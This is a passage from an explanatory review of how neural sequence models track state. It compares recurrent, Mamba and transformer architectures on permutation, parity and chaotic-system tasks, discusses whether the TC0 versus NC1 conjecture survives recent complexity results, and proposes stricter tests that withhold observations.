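where the input $x_t$ selects the matrix $A_{x_t}$. Any shuffle of five objects is a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones, so a hidden state of five numbers can follow the order exactly. The update is still linear in the hidden state, so computers can run it in parallel. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) found that a single layer of this general kind learns permutation composition. In the modulo-5 task with lengths up to 30, Ebrahimi and colleagues' version learned from final answers alone with 1,100 sequences, where the LSTM failed. The cost is size, since a hidden state of 256 numbers needs a matrix of 65,536 at every step instead of 256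 multipliers.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out another drawback of recurrent models of this kind. Their hidden state has a fixed size, so they are weaker than transformers when a task requires recalling many details from the input. This is one argument for combining recurrent layers with attention.

Transformers can gain depth by writing out intermediate steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, they can in theory track any system with finitely many states, including the five objects. Current language models can write such steps or run a program, so the limit applies to what they compute in one pass. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) instead feeds internal activations back into a two-layer transformer, with an extra layer that takes up 7% of its parameters. It reports an advantage over the plain version on $S_5$.

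Mamba illustrates why rankings on chaotic data don't transfer. It was the best of the trained networks at filtering noisy Lorenz-96 readings, but on modular addition it reused what it had learned across sequence lengths only slightly better than the transformer did, and no better under some kinds of supervision. Mamba multiplies each hidden number by a factor between 0 and 1 at every step, so the number fades unless new input renews it. Fading helps with filtering because old evidence about a chaotic state becomes less useful, but tracking parity requires keeping a bit at full strength. A model could track parity with a single number by multiplying it by $-1$ for each 1 in the input, but Mamba's usual design doesn't allow negative multipliers.

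### Does the assumption survive the results of autumn 2026?

The limits above depend on $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, which nobody has proved. *M²RNN* overstates what is known by stating the limit on transformers without this condition. The conjecture's current status needs checking because AI systems settled several old problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026, and one widely used assumption turned out to be false.

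That assumption was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula with $n$ variables can be satisfied takes time $2^{cn}$ for some positive $c$. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains the faster algorithm that refuted it. The algorithm still takes much more than polynomial time. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contain only problems with fast algorithms, so the refutation doesn't affect whether they are equal.

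In November, AI-written proofs established $\mathsf{VP} \neq \mathsf{VNP}$, a statement about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow writes that this result neither implies the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits nor gives a technique for proving it.

Another new result is a lower bound on the work needed to decide whether a list contains a repeated item. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes the bound as slightly more than linear. This bound cannot separate the two classes either, because a constant-depth circuit can find repeats by comparing all pairs at once.

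*Learning to Read Events* and *The Lagrangian Brain*, both from November 2026, still rely on $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ as a conjecture. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) appeared, and a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ do. The conjecture therefore still stands unproved, though the exponential time hypothesis had also been a standard assumption since 1999. If the conjecture is false, a constant-depth method for tracking five objects exists, but a model would still have to learn it in training.

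### Tests that withhold observations

A continuous task is more like the parity task when the tester withholds observations for a while, because the model has to keep track of the state internally. In a free run, where the model receives its own predictions as input, it also gets no new observations. But if it predicts the full state, it can read that state back at each step, so it needs little internal memory.

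*Simulation-Free Learning of GP-SDEs from Irregular Observations* (2026) tests a model on Lorenz series that include small random kicks, with most of each series hidden. Each series lasts one time unit and has 41 sampling points, but the model receives only nine noisy readings from a randomly placed window of 0.4 time units. It must learn the equations' rates of change and reconstruct the states. The error in the rates was 0.32 when the encoder received the times of the readings and 2.83 when it did not. However, the hidden part lasts only 0.6 time units, over which an error in the Lorenz system grows on average by a factor of only 1.7. The experiment also compares two encoders for one method and doesn't test which architectures can hold a state.

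Other designs hide only part of the system. *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) shows one Lorenz variable at a time and switches every 10 samples, so each variable goes unseen for 0.5 time units. But another variable is always visible and carries information about the hidden ones, so the design doesn't isolate memory. *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (2026) removes stretches averaging about 70 minutes from one Seattle road detector's traffic-speed readings, then tests recovery of the missing values and forecasts up to 30 minutes after the gap. The other detectors keep reporting, so this design doesn't isolate memory either.

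The closest discrete counterpart is *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), which turns shuffles into records of an interactive programming session where print commands occasionally reveal the state. Transformers failed, and linear recurrent models capable of tracking shuffles did very well. When the models could not see every action, the linear models could do worse than non-linear ones, so a ranking from fully visible shuffles may not hold when some actions are hidden.

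A stricter test could use the logistic map at $r = 4$. The model would see one value, receive blank inputs for $n$ steps, and then report the current value. The correct answer, plotted against the starting value, is a curve with $2^{n-1}$ humps, or 512 for ten steps. A recurrent model can apply the same parabola ten times, while a transformer that answers in one pass must fit all ten applications into its layers. Chaos limits the number of blank steps, because an initial error of one millionth makes the answer useless after about 19 steps.

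The Lorenz task described above, in which the model sees the sign of $x$ once and only $z$ afterwards, could test state tracking over longer stretches. It amounts to a parity task, because the answer flips each time $x$ crosses zero. None of the studies described here has run this test.

### What the continuous tasks add

Discrete tasks leave out several difficulties of real-world state tracking, including noise. When a model tracks the arrangement of five objects, the state is one of 120 possibilities, so the model can correct a small internal error by moving to the nearest valid state. A continuous state has no such set of valid values, so rounding can't remove the error that remains after filtering.

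Chaotic systems also test how precisely a model has learned the rule. Addition modulo 5 has 25 combinations of state and input, and a model that learns all 25 can stay correct on strings of any length, as the LSTM nearly did. No trained network reproduces the Lorenz equations perfectly, and its errors grow over time, so the length of an accurate forecast measures how closely the network has learned them.

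Continuous tasks also give partial credit. On the Lorenz system, a slightly better estimate of the state gives a slightly better forecast, so testers can rank imperfect models that would all score the same on a parity test. A model computing the parity of random bits is right only half the time, the same as guessing, if it ignores even one bit, so a final-answer score gives training almost no signal of progress. This probably contributes to the transformer's failure on long parity strings when it is trained only on final answers.

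Some benchmarks with similar names don't test state tracking. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026), for example, uses 40,886 questions to test what language models know about chaos. Tracking in practice often mixes the two kinds of task described here. A robot has to estimate the position of its arm from noisy sensors and also remember whether it has closed a valve that it can no longer see. Ebrahimi and colleagues say their findings still need to be extended to physical control, among other settings. A test of physical control would need both noisy readings and changes that the model sees only once.
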